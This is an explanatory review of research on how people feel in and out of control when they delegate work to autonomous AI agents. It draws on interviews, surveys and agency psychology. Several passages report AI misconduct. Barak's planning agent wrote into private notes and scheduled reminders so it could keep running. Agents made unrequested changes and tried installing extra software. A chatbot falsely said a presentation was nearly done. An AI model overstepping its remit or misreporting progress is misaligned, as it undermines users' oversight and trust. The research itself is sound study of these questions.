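# Feeling in control and out of control when working with autonomous AI agents

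## What it means to feel in control of work done by an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions for a person, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps. Some people who hand work to agents report that they can do more than before, and some report that they no longer fully direct, or even follow, what the software does on their behalf. Psychologists study such experiences as part of the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The "agency" in this term is the person's, not the AI agent's.

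### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot answers a question, and the person then pastes in the paragraph, runs the code or sends the email. An agent takes over those next steps. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage records from OpenAI's agent Codex, describes the difference as one of delegation. The user hands over a task with several steps, and the agent inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents on its own.

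*What working with agents is like (for educators who don't know)* (Caulfield, 2026) gives a small example for people who know only chatbots. Caulfield runs a website that charts the actions of US presidential administrations by significance and controversy. The charts all centred on a score of 4, which Caulfield suspected was not the average. Caulfield asked an agent how to adjust them. The agent went through 31,062 rated events, reported averages of 3.83 and 2.65, and proposed three changes. Caulfield liked two and had doubts about the third. Caulfield never told the agent how to check the averages or asked it to review the chart labels, which it criticised anyway.

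Delegation here means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task on one's behalf, close to the definition in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such handovers fail. People have long delegated to machines, but older automation worked within a fixed set of actions. An agent has to interpret a vague instruction in ordinary language, and the vaguer the instruction, the more the agent has to decide.

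The example throughout this section is a person who asks an agent to sort a crowded mailbox and send three replies. The person chose the goal, and the agent chose the steps, including which folders to create, which messages to treat as junk and how to word the replies. Sorting and replying carry different risks, because the person can move a misfiled newsletter back to the inbox but cannot unsend a reply. People seem to notice this sort of difference. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that someone may willingly let an agent handle calendar scheduling but not send email.

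### Permission prompts, auto-approve and interruption

Agent products give the user a few ways to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes them for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action before taking it, and this request is called a permission prompt. In the mailbox case, an agent might ask whether to archive forty newsletters, and it would move nothing until the user clicked yes. The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Interruption means stopping the agent while it works, usually to correct it or take over. The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question.

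An approval prompt lets a person decide before the agent acts. Under auto-approve, the person can still interrupt, but only if they are watching and the action takes long enough to catch. Someone who sees the agent filing messages in the wrong folder has time to stop it, but they may have only a second or two if it is drafting a rude reply.

### How long agents now work alone

Most stretches of unattended work were still short at the start of 2026. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked on a request before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

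By late 2026 some people were leaving agents alone all night. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. The model worked for 26% of that time, a little under four hours. The rest was waiting, much of it for tests and builds. A manager agent approved each plan, sent the result to two AI reviewers, merged the finished feature and started the next. Software therefore gave the approvals that Blahunka would otherwise have given at permission prompts. One programmer's elaborate set-up is little evidence of what a typical session is like, but it shows what an ordinary developer could arrange by November 2026.

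Other agents work without a clear start or end. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that are inactive most of the time. They start when an event arrives or a timer goes off, work for a while, store what they will need later and become inactive again. An always-on version of the mailbox agent would start sorting whenever new mail came in. The person would have set the goal once, perhaps weeks earlier, and might not be at a computer when the agent sent a reply. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), an article for software engineers, is about agents whose tasks run for days or weeks.

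Many of the larger and more precise figures for how long agents can work measure something other than time spent working alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons", which give the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025, Anthropic gives METR's estimate as nearly five hours. This figure measures the difficulty of the task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as time spent acting alone. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

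The same caution applies to OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers, which EconoTimes (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. In October agents finished 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those in the four-to-eight-hour band, up from 13%. The hours are again human effort. Still, the figures bear on control in one way: a growing share of fairly large jobs now reaches the end without anyone stepping in. (Researchers may also have changed what they handed over, so better agents need not explain the whole rise.)

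### The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency

Psychologists divide the sense of agency into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective, and accompanies an action while one is thinking about something else. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls it "the background buzz of control". It depends heavily on signals from the body's own movements. The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer to the question "did I cause or control that?" It draws on the feeling and on the person's beliefs about the situation.

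The feeling of having done something can differ from the belief that one did it. Suppose someone alone in a room presses a switch and something quite unexpected happens. The mismatch works against any feeling of having done it, but since nobody else is there, the person concludes "that must have been me". Moore uses a case like this to show that beliefs can overrule the feeling. However, there is less evidence for the split between feeling and belief than its popularity suggests. When Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, they knew of only one experiment on how the two interact, which found that they could separate.

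This scheme is harder to apply to delegated work. If the person with the mailbox approves a single move and the message disappears from the inbox at once, a finger movement has a prompt result, as with pressing any other button. If the person comes back after lunch to find everything sorted, there was no movement for a feeling to accompany. The sense of control is then mostly a judgement, based on the person's beliefs that they asked for this, knew roughly what the agent was going to do, and did not pick the folders.

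### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking participants, after a task, to rate how much control they had, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7, or to say whether they caused the outcome. Ratings are easy to collect and can be used for work of any length. However, they are open to demand effects, in which participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. As Moore points out, people are also only dimly aware of their own agency while they act, so a rating may depend a good deal on reflection afterwards.

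Researchers have to measure the feeling of agency indirectly, because asking people about it turns it into a judgement. The most common measure is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review of research on automated cars, describes the original procedure. A participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds, presses a key at a moment of their choosing, and then hears a tone. Afterwards, the participant reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone.

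Take a tone that comes 500 milliseconds (ms) after the press. The participant places the press 15 ms too late and the tone 35 ms too early. The judged interval is then

500 − 15 − 35 = 450 ms,

and the interval has shrunk by 50 ms in the participant's experience. A simpler version drops the clock and asks for the interval directly, to which the participant answers "450".

The 50 ms means little on its own because people misjudge short intervals anyway, so experimenters need a comparison. In the clock version, participants also time a press that causes nothing and a tone that follows no press, and experimenters subtract those errors. With direct estimates, experimenters can compare intervals that the participant's own action started with intervals that it did not. If the same person judges a 500 ms interval they did not start to be 490 ms long, the binding is 40 ms rather than 50.

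Most researchers take a larger binding effect as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency, though some attribute the effect to the perception of cause and effect in general. The measure's short time range is a greater limitation for delegated work. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) recommend it for devices such as keyboards and touch screens because it works at intervals of under a second, but they caution that it may be poorly suited to longer interactions. An agent that sorts mail for twenty minutes takes far longer than that to produce a result. A researcher could measure binding when the user clicks "approve", but that would measure binding for the click rather than for the agent's work.

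### Control a person feels and control a person has

Perceived control is how much control a person believes they have. Actual control is how far the person can direct, stop or undo what happens. Moore collects cases where people believe they have control but don't. Most of the buttons at New York pedestrian crossings do nothing, because timers change the lights, and most people who press them never notice. In the 1960s the sociologist James Henslin saw that cab drivers playing dice in St. Louis threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one.

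People can also feel less in control than they are. Someone who believes the mailbox agent has permanently deleted three hundred messages may feel helpless even though all of them are in a recoverable folder. So a person's report of feeling in or out of control cannot settle whether they were in control.

A second distinction is between goal-level control, which covers what is to be achieved and whether the result is accepted, and process-level control, which covers the steps taken to reach that result. In the mailbox case, the person has given up most process-level control. They nominally keep goal-level control, but they can't reject a reply that has already been sent.

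Some laboratory work suggests that control over the goal matters more than control over the details. Limerick and colleagues describe experiments by Devpriya Kumar and Narayanan Srinivasan in which, once people had control over the goal, their control over finer movements no longer affected their sense of agency. If the same held for delegation, people might feel in control of an agent's work while leaving the details to it. But the details in those experiments were perception and hand movements within a person's own action, which is different from letting an agent judge which of a client's emails deserve an answer.

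People who use agents seem to treat these questions separately. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should have authority over decisions with serious consequences. Some of this had little to do with trust or money, as participants also valued taking part in certain activities for its own sake.

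The sense of agency is different from both psychological ownership and responsibility. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whoever produced it. The person may think of the sorted mailbox as "my system" while knowing that the agent devised it, or may dictate every word of a reply and still feel that it sounds like someone else. (Research on the body uses "sense of ownership" differently, for the experience that an arm or a leg is one's own.) Responsibility is about who must answer for what happened. If one of the three replies insults a client, the person will probably have to apologise, and may feel guilty, even without having seen the wording. So asking people whether the work is theirs, or whether they are to blame, does not establish whether they felt in control of it.

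### The exact question

A person can feel both in control and out of control of the same piece of delegated work. The two feelings may attach to different parts of the work. Someone who says "I got exactly the mailbox I asked for, and I have no idea how it decided what to throw out" has reported both. Whether the person could in fact have directed or stopped the agent is a different question and needs separate evidence.

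Much of the evidence that looks relevant doesn't show that the same person feels both in control and out of control of the same work. Suppose 100 users answer a survey, 45 agree that they feel in control when they use agents, and 45 agree that they have lost track of what agents do. Perhaps nobody agreed with both statements, and the two feelings belong to different users. If 70 users had agreed with the first statement and 60 with the second, at least 30 must have agreed with both. But even those 30 might have been thinking of different jobs, such as managing a mailbox for one statement and a large programming project for the other.

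Change over time can look the same. A person may feel in control on Monday and lost on Friday, after the agent has sent something odd. That change of mind is worth knowing about, but it is a different finding, and a weekly average would hide it.

The form of a question can also hide mixed feelings. On a single scale from "no control" to "full control", a person who feels both in control and out of control may well choose the middle, and so may a person who has no strong feeling either way. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask about the two feelings separately or let people explain in their own words.

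## What people say in interviews, diaries and surveys

Some of the clearest reports of feeling both in and out of control come from people who run agents and write about it under their own names. They are a small, unusual and self-selected sample. Most of them write software, and an unknown number of users with less interesting experiences wrote nothing. But these writers often say what each feeling was about, and most of the larger studies did not include that question.

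### Both feelings about the same work

*What the agents actually did* (Junee, 2026) describes four months in which Junee ran three companies and several side projects through agents, giving many of the instructions by voice note. In one week the system started more than 1,100 agents on 24 projects, and 1,089 of them finished. On the busiest nights, more than two dozen ran while Junee slept. Junee writes with some awe about sending off ideas from a ski lift and finding the work done back at the lodge, but also kept thinking, "wait, am I handing away my agency here?"

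Both feelings are about the same four months of work, but different parts of it. Junee still decides what matters, reads the results and does not let agents send email on their own. The agents do most of the steps in between. Junee answers the doubt almost as soon as it appears, arguing that choosing and judging are a higher form of agency than doing. Junee is also turning the system into a product and sells consulting on it, which is a reason to play up the sense of command. It is less of a reason to admit the doubt, although a little candour can help a sales pitch.

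In *5,000 Lines of Trust*, Kannar describes one 5,000-line change to a program. Kannar planned it closely, played a smaller part while agents wrote it, and reviewed the code after a second team of agents had done so. Kannar admits to exaggerating a bit about how finished it was. Kannar feels like a conductor and still claims the design, but relies heavily on long documentation to understand the details and expects to need the agents again when something breaks. Kannar has kept control over the design but lost it over the code and the steps that produced it.

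Kannar asks what becomes of an intention that is "no longer directly in my control". The intention is still Kannar's, but the agents carry it out. Two other remarks concern different subjects. Kannar compares the year to a speeding train without brakes, which is about the pace of change, and asks whether the result is still "my code", which is about psychological ownership.

Junee and Kannar lose control of the steps but keep control of the goals. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, describes losing some control of the goals as well (Willison, 2026). Willison had been asking for whole new features without reviewing how the AI built them. This worked surprisingly well, but Willison got lost in the resulting projects. Without a firm idea of what the programs could do, Willison found each new feature harder to think about, and eventually could not decide with confidence what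 to build next. There may therefore be a limit to how many steps a person can hand over while keeping control of the goals, because choosing a sensible goal takes some knowledge of what already exists. However, Willison reports good results rather than a feeling of command, so this account is a looser match than Kannar's.

Willison was commenting on an essay by Margaret-Anne Storey about "cognitive debt", the understanding people fail to build up when they produce software too fast. Storey had coached a student team that got stuck in its seventh or eighth week. The students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and none of them could explain the reasons for parts of the design. By then they had lost much of their control over the program, whether or not they felt they had.

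Researchers may have similar trouble with results. In *The Apprentice's Sorcerer*, Ansell describes using Claude Code for a month and suddenly feeling able to do far more than before. One task was to find out whether British voters had changed their minds about the politician Nigel Farage. Ansell chose the survey data, which covered thirty rounds of questions, and Claude Code chose the measures. Ansell was glad of its choice because it showed a rise in strong dislike that wasn't visible in the averages, which had stayed steady.

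Yet Ansell also asks whether researchers understand the results they get this way, or just find it more comfortable to assume that the agent was right. Ansell had some reason to ask, because a website that Claude Code had built for Ansell got the links to articles wrong about half the time. But Ansell raises the worry about agents in general, so the essay only suggests that both feelings arose about the same task.

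In *On Working with Wizards*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick argues that for a growing range of complex tasks, people get sophisticated output from a vague request and have no part in the process. He says this turns them from collaborators into "supplicants who receive the output".

### Unease about pace, numbers and the future

Much of the unease in other accounts has little to do with steering a particular piece of work. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, describes setting several research agents going before a dawn hike and later reading reports that would each have taken about a week to write by hand. Clark compares the agents to an army at one's command and says that the sense of all this potential work "gnaws at me". Clark feels guilty about leaving the agents idle while playing with a toddler, which is a pressure to use control more. Clark does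 not report losing any control, though the essay predicts that agents will soon work "for my ends and theirs".

Speed bothers some people too. In *agents are here*, Walker describes being afraid at first to let agents work freely on anything users depended on. The February 2026 entry begins, "It got fast. Too fast."

For others, the feeling depends on how they set up the work. Matsen, in *The human experience of coding with an agent*, is content to keep one agent running on a separate monitor. Trying to run many at once left Matsen "frazzled" and with a lot of bad code. Matsen also worries about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over more of its work. Matsen lists this worry with other ethical concerns, including unemployment and environmental damage, and does not connect it with the agent on the monitor.

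*write code not specs* (softwaredoug, 2026) contrasts two ways of working with an agent. In the first, the programmer writes a specification, leaves the agent to work, and drifts off to social media before "coming back lost 15 minutes later". In the second, the programmer starts by working carefully on the details and gradually gives the agent more of the work. The agent eventually maintains 99% of the system, and the programmer still knows how it works. If that is right, the sense of control depends less on how much of the work a person does than on how much of it they understand. However, the account describes only one feeling for each way of working.

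In a 2025 account of losing control, Barak describes asking an agent to plan a Brit, the Jewish circumcision ceremony, for a son about to be born. The agent could keep working without further input. It began sensibly by researching rabbis and venues, but then started calculating guest numbers and drafting invitations inside Barak's private notes. Barak felt invaded. The agent had also set itself four reminders to continue over the next four days. Barak deleted them, shut the agent down and had not used it again by the time of writing.

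Barak felt overwhelmed by an agent that could still be stopped, and so had more control than it felt like. But it was only slightly more, since the agent would have started up again if its four reminders had gone unnoticed. In another project, Barak built a tool that suggests replies on Twitter and deliberately required the user to submit each tweet and paste in each reply by hand. Barak doubts a fully automatic version would have been tempting even if 99% of its replies were good.

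Some people who use agents report no loss of control. In *Working with agents doesn't feel like flow*, de hÓra describes a loop of setting a direction, watching, judging, stepping in and trying again, and compares it to playing a demanding game. It is fun, but tiring because it takes constant low-level vigilance. The programmer Obie Fernandez, whom Willison (2025) quotes, thinks that agents "clear space" for people who care more about decisions than about typing code. People can evidently feel both in control and out of control, but not everyone who uses agents a lot does. Part of the difference may be that de hÓra watches the agent closely, while Junee is often asleep.

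### How professional developers stay in control

De hÓra's habits resemble those of the experienced programmers studied in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting whatever the AI writes instead of reviewing it carefully. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed each of them for another half hour and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

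The 13 developers controlled their agents closely. Eleven did more than pure debugging, and all eleven controlled the design, either by writing the plan, revising the agent's draft or having the agent polish their own. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Two had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per instruction.

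Three developers on unfamiliar tasks took a looser approach, giving up much of their control over how the programming was done but keeping the ability to reject what the agent did. They said what they wanted, let the agent lead the programming and did not necessarily read its code. They still watched its decisions and checked what the program did, and two of them refused extra software that the agent tried to install.

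These sessions are stronger evidence of actual control, which the researchers saw developers use, than of the feeling of control. Huang and colleagues did not explicitly ask whether people wanted control, but inferred it from what they did and wrote. Developers may also read code more carefully than usual when they are thinking aloud on a video call with researchers.

The survey answers support the same conclusion. On average, respondents said they had to change the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 mentioned setting the requirements and design themselves. None said agents were suitable for working completely on their own. They also enjoyed the work, rating it 5.1 out of 6 compared with programming without agents. However, Huang and colleagues recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They contacted 4,141 users and got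 249 responses, before removing those that did not qualify. Developers who had given up on agents in frustration were therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

One developer in the observed group, P7, expressed both satisfaction and a loss of control. P7 was building a machine-learning system and felt good when an agent got a simple task right, but did not enjoy it when the agent would "start changing and changing stuff without me actually understanding what's going on". P7 was one of the nine who reviewed every change, so reviewing does not guarantee that a person feels able to follow the changes. The two remarks may not concern the same job, because the satisfaction was about simple tasks and the complaint was about a general habit of agents. Others had noticed this habit too, and eight of the 13 said that agents might do more than they had asked for, such as creating extra files.

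The study describes the agents of 2025. Huang and colleagues thought better tools might reduce the need to read code line by line, but they expected people to keep supervising. Junee's overnight runs allow little of the close watching that the 13 developers practised.

### Gains in ability and fear of losing it

Outside software, the most detailed testimony is mostly about chatbots. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Singapore and Berlin between April and June 2025. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund the work. The main participants, who all used a chatbot daily, kept a video diary of three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each country, four of them also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, so that the researchers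 could compare what participants said about themselves with what the other person had noticed.

The most common experience was a stronger sense of personal agency. Participants described five kinds of gains, and most reported more than one. The names are pseudonyms.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Get particular tasks done | Liam identified a door part from a photo |
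| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar used long philosophical conversations to organise ideas |
| Affective | Understand and manage feelings | Angela got past anger to a clearer judgement |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy compared personality profiles to prepare for an interview |
| Structural | Find a way through institutions | Koh learned enough about autism services to question clinicians |

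Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean the ability to take meaningful action in the world, a broader meaning than it has for psychologists who study the sense of agency. They state that perceiving a gain in agency is not the same as directly feeling in control. Koh, whose son is autistic, said of dealing with clinicians, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control." Someone can gain that kind of control without having any view on who controls the chatbot.

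This broader meaning helps to explain why failures put so few people off. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She had lost control of one job but still felt more capable in general, which mattered more to her.

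Many participants also feared that AI was weakening some of their abilities. Travis felt relief when AI helped with data analysis, but he worried about losing his mental agility. When he had a simple sum to do, he had to resist asking a chatbot and tell himself to do it in his head. He was relieved to get work done and afraid of what his mind would be able to do later, but neither feeling was about directing the AI while it worked.

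Many people felt more able to run their own lives with AI, but they rarely felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about how AI would change things and said she couldn't stop it.

How much agency people felt they had gained also depended on their circumstances. Those with unpredictable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Among those with little confidence in their own judgement, the sense of agency rose and fell more. Lila kept revising the same work emails with AI and then blamed herself for wasting time. Isaac, who already felt in charge of his life, used AI often and reported no gain in agency. If the same holds for agents, two people could give an agent the same instructions, get the same result and report quite different degrees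 of control.

Beacock and colleagues say that many participants reported both gains and serious reservations, but they do not say how many. They chose to interview early adopters who used AI heavily, though most were very sceptical about its effects on society. They also warn that some of the gains may be illusory. The interviews took place before agents were widespread.

### Hopes and fears in 80,508 interviews

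Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that a version of Claude held with 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in one week of December 2025. Claude asked them what they would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

Claude also sorted the answers, putting each person's main hope into one category but allowing several for their worries. Respondents had 2.3 worries on average. Claude picked out quotations too, and Anthropic's staff checked those chosen for publication for details that might identify someone.

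About 22% of people raised a worry that Claude classified as "autonomy and agency", or about 17,600 people if the share applies to everyone interviewed. It was the third most common category of worry, behind unreliability at 27% and just behind jobs and the economy. People were asked how AI might develop, and the category covers AI that makes decisions without oversight, people becoming passive and people having to use AI against their will. It would include both someone who objects to an employer's AI policy and someone who has lost track of an agent, so the figure doesn't show how many people feel out of control of their work.

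At least one person in the category described a loss they were already experiencing. A student in Japan felt that Claude, not the student, was drawing the line between them. The student added that even this remark didn't feel like their own opinion. Anthropic counted worries about losing skills separately, at 16%.

Anthropic also reports that hope and alarm exist side by side in the same people. It examined five pairs of benefits and harms:

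- learning, and losing the ability to think for oneself
- better decisions, and bad ones caused by unreliable answers
- emotional support, and emotional dependence
- saving time, and only seeming to save it
- economic opportunity, and losing one's livelihood

In every pair of a benefit and a harm, people who mentioned the benefit were more likely than others to mention the harm. The link was strongest for emotional support. People who valued it were three times as likely as others to fear dependence.

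This may sound as if most people had mixed feelings about emotional support, but few mentioned both sides. About 16% of respondents brought up the benefit, 12% the harm, and 22% at least one of them. The share who brought up both is therefore

16 + 12 − 22 = 6%.

If the two had been unrelated, about 2% of people would have mentioned both by chance (0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 0.02). The actual overlap was three times that, but still only about one person in 17. None of the five pairs contrasts control with loss of control, so there is no such figure for those feelings.

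The interview may also have encouraged people to sound torn, because it asked for a hope and then for something that would go against it. Anthropic replies that this would have affected all the pairs about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3 times what chance would produce. That is a good argument that the format doesn't explain all of the overlap, but it could still explain some. People who give long answers could also have added to the overlap, since they tend to mention more of everything.

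The quotation closest to the strict question is from a lawyer in Israel who saves time by using AI to review contracts but fears losing the ability to read without help. The lawyer's hope and fear concern the same kind of task, but they are about saving time and losing skill, and the lawyer does not say who was in control of the review. All the respondents were active Claude users, so the sample excluded anyone who had felt out of control and quit.

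### Approving work and being in charge of it

Surveys about delegation come closer to addressing the division between goals and steps. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine imagined tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 15% were for the entire task and 16% were for none of it. Communication had the highest share of answers for the entire task, at 25%. In mental health and emotional support, 32% of answers were for none of it.

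On a scale from 1 to 5, the same people rated their trust in an AI agent at 3.0 on average, compared with 3.4 for both a human worker and a team of a human and an AI. When they imagined such a team, their wish for the AI to take the lead averaged 2.7.

The researchers conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say, but the evidence for the "final say" part is weaker than this suggests. Participants who wanted any automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task, and one researcher sorted 2,156 of these answers. 48% asked the AI to carry out the task and 66% asked it to help or advise, including 26% that asked for both. Only 9% explicitly kept a right for the person to review, choose, approve or overrule. Others may have taken that right for granted, since the question did not ask about it directly. Still, the person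 who wanted an AI to ask before confirming any appointment was one of a fairly small group who stated such a condition. All of these participants were describing arrangements they would like, so their answers don't show how it would feel to live with them.

Approving an AI's work does not always make people feel in charge. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people in August 2026 about two real tasks they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. One respondent said of the second kind, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." That person had looked over the work and was presumably free to reject it. So a person could have the arrangement that participants in the delegation survey asked for and still feel that the AI was in control.

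People could feel that work was theirs even when they had done little of it. Among tasks that felt like their own, respondents said they could definitely have done 42% without AI, compared with 63% among tasks that did not. One executive felt ownership of graphic novels with AI-generated pictures, and compared using AI to hiring an artist, but felt little ownership of a refund that an AI agent had negotiated with Amazon. A research mentor felt ownership of speech-recognition software that a team of agents was building.

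An artisan had twice used AI to find out what was wrong with a car, passively receiving the answer one time and steering the search the other. Only the diagnosis from the steered search felt like the artisan's own, a difference the artisan put down to who had directed the search. Understanding the work also mattered, since a respondent who could not follow most of a program's code would not call it "my work at all" and did not feel responsible for it.

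Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one task in which they felt ownership and one in which they did not. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task and 49 described both. Those 49 responses are not evidence of mixed feelings, because the instructions required respondents to report opposite feelings about different tasks. The questions were about ownership rather than control, although many respondents explained their sense of ownership by who had made the decisions. The researchers recruited mainly through their own networks, universities and social media, and most respondents were well-educated Americans who use AI heavily.

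### Where self-reports can go wrong

People can be sincere in describing how much control they had and still be mistaken. They can misjudge even simpler things about working with AI, such as whether it saves them time. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Joel Becker and others in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower when they could use it.

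Researchers can check an estimate of speed by timing the work, but to check a feeling of control they would have to see whether the person could stop, redirect or undo what the agent was doing. In these studies, only the 13 sessions that Huang and colleagues watched come close to such a check, and the developers in those sessions mostly worked in small steps that were easy to correct.

All of these reports are also judgements of agency, usually made after the event. Someone looking back on four months of using agents, or on a task from last week, cannot recover the immediate feeling of approving one step. Memory is selective too. Wei and colleagues' respondents had typically used AI for nine of 17 kinds of task in the past month, but they mostly chose to describe work that had produced something substantial. They seldom picked the small requests that make up much of everyday use, so there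 is little testimony about how much control people feel over those.

The most serious gap in interviews, diaries and surveys is that they miss losses of control that nobody notices. Someone who believes that an agent has stopped when it hasn't will tell an interviewer that everything is fine. Barak could write about the four reminders only after finding them. Unnoticed losses are more likely to show up in usage records, which show what people do, or in reports of things going wrong.

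## Theories of how both feelings can occur together

Most theories that might explain how someone can feel both in control and out of control of the same work are older than AI agents. Psychologists and engineers developed them to explain hand movements, industrial plants and mobile email, so they apply only loosely to an agent that sorts a mailbox. Some are about feelings of control, while others are about how much control a person actually has.

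### Comparing a prediction with a result

In the comparator model, as Moore describes it, a person's goal leads the motor system to send a command to the muscles. The brain uses a copy of this command to predict what the movement will look and feel like, then compares the prediction with what the senses register. If the two match, the person feels that they made the movement, and if not, they feel that they didn't.

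On a strict reading of this model, the person with the mailbox should feel agency over clicking "approve" but not over the sorting. The person isn't moving while the agent works, so there is no command to copy and no prediction to compare.

An experiment by Daniel Wegner and two colleagues, described in *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008), counts against the strict reading. Participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's hands appeared where the participants' own hands would normally be. Participants felt more agency over the other person's hands when they heard an instruction before each movement, but not when the instruction came afterward. The participants' own arms stayed still, so their brains had no motor command to copy.

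The comparator model may also be too narrow to cover delegated work. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, argue that it grew out of experiments on the sensations that people's own movements produce, and that most researchers have not separated these sensations from events in the outside world. An agent sorting a mailbox is an event in the outside world, so the model could be right about clicks without explaining how people feel about what an agent does afterwards.

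### Thought as the apparent cause

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, put much less weight on the motor system. They think people infer that they caused an act when it meets three conditions:

- **Priority:** the thought of the act came shortly before it.
- **Consistency:** the thought fits what happened.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing else appears to have caused the act.

They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves, and later it moves again just as the reader thinks of it. The reader would start to feel responsible for the movement, but not if a passing lumberjack were moving the branch.

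In the mailbox case, the agent plays the lumberjack's role. The person thought of a sorted mailbox, and then the mailbox was sorted, which seems to meet the first two conditions. But the agent is an obvious rival cause, so the third condition fails. The person should feel to some extent that they caused the result, but less than if they had sorted the mail by hand.

Using a long-running agent may also violate the priority condition. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that the thought has to come within about three seconds of the act, or thirty at most, because people's minds soon move on. An earlier plan meets the condition only if the person recalls it as the act happens. Someone who gave the instruction before lunch and was eating when the agent sent the replies had no such thought at the right time.

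Wegner and Wheatley tested the timing on 51 students. Each student shared control of a computer mouse with a confederate, who secretly worked for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects and stopped every half minute or so. On four trials the confederate tried to force a stop at a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

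Students then rated how far they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100%. Their ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than at the other two times. Forced stops averaged 52%, close to the 56% for stops they were free to make themselves. However, the confederate could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 answers were usable at each time point, and only eight students had usable answers at all four. The result supports the theory but is not strong evidence for exact time limits.

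People can also credit others with their own actions. Wegner and Wheatley describe a study in which participants tried to sense a confederate's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" on that person's behalf. Although the confederate had not heard the questions, participants answered 87% of them correctly and attributed 37% of the influence on these answers to the confederate. Users of AI agents might make the same mistake and credit the agent with decisions that their own instructions determined.

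If this theory holds for delegated work, showing people the agent's plan a few seconds before it acts should make the result feel more like their own doing, even if they can't change the plan. Showing them the same plan an hour earlier should have much less effect.

A further effect makes the mailbox case harder to predict. Wegner and Wheatley cite evidence that people tend to give more credit to earlier events in a chain of causes. They use it to explain why people under hypnosis credit the hypnotist, whose suggestion came first, rather than their own thoughts. A person who instructs an agent also comes first in the chain, which should increase their sense of having caused the result. The agent's obvious part in the result should reduce that sense, and the theory gives no way to work out which effect is larger.

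### When the feeling and the judgement disagree

In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) argue that each of these theories explains only part of the sense of agency. The comparator model might explain the immediate feeling, but not a belief about who did something. Wegner's theory can explain such beliefs, but an inference made after the event would come too late to guide movement. The brain has to register at once which changes in what a person sees come from their own movements, or the world would appear unstable. Even crickets can tell events they produce from events they don't, probably without reasoning about causes.

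*Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* defends the comparator model in reply to an earlier paper by Synofzik and others. It argues that the case of a patient known as G.L. supports the model, although critics had used the case against it.

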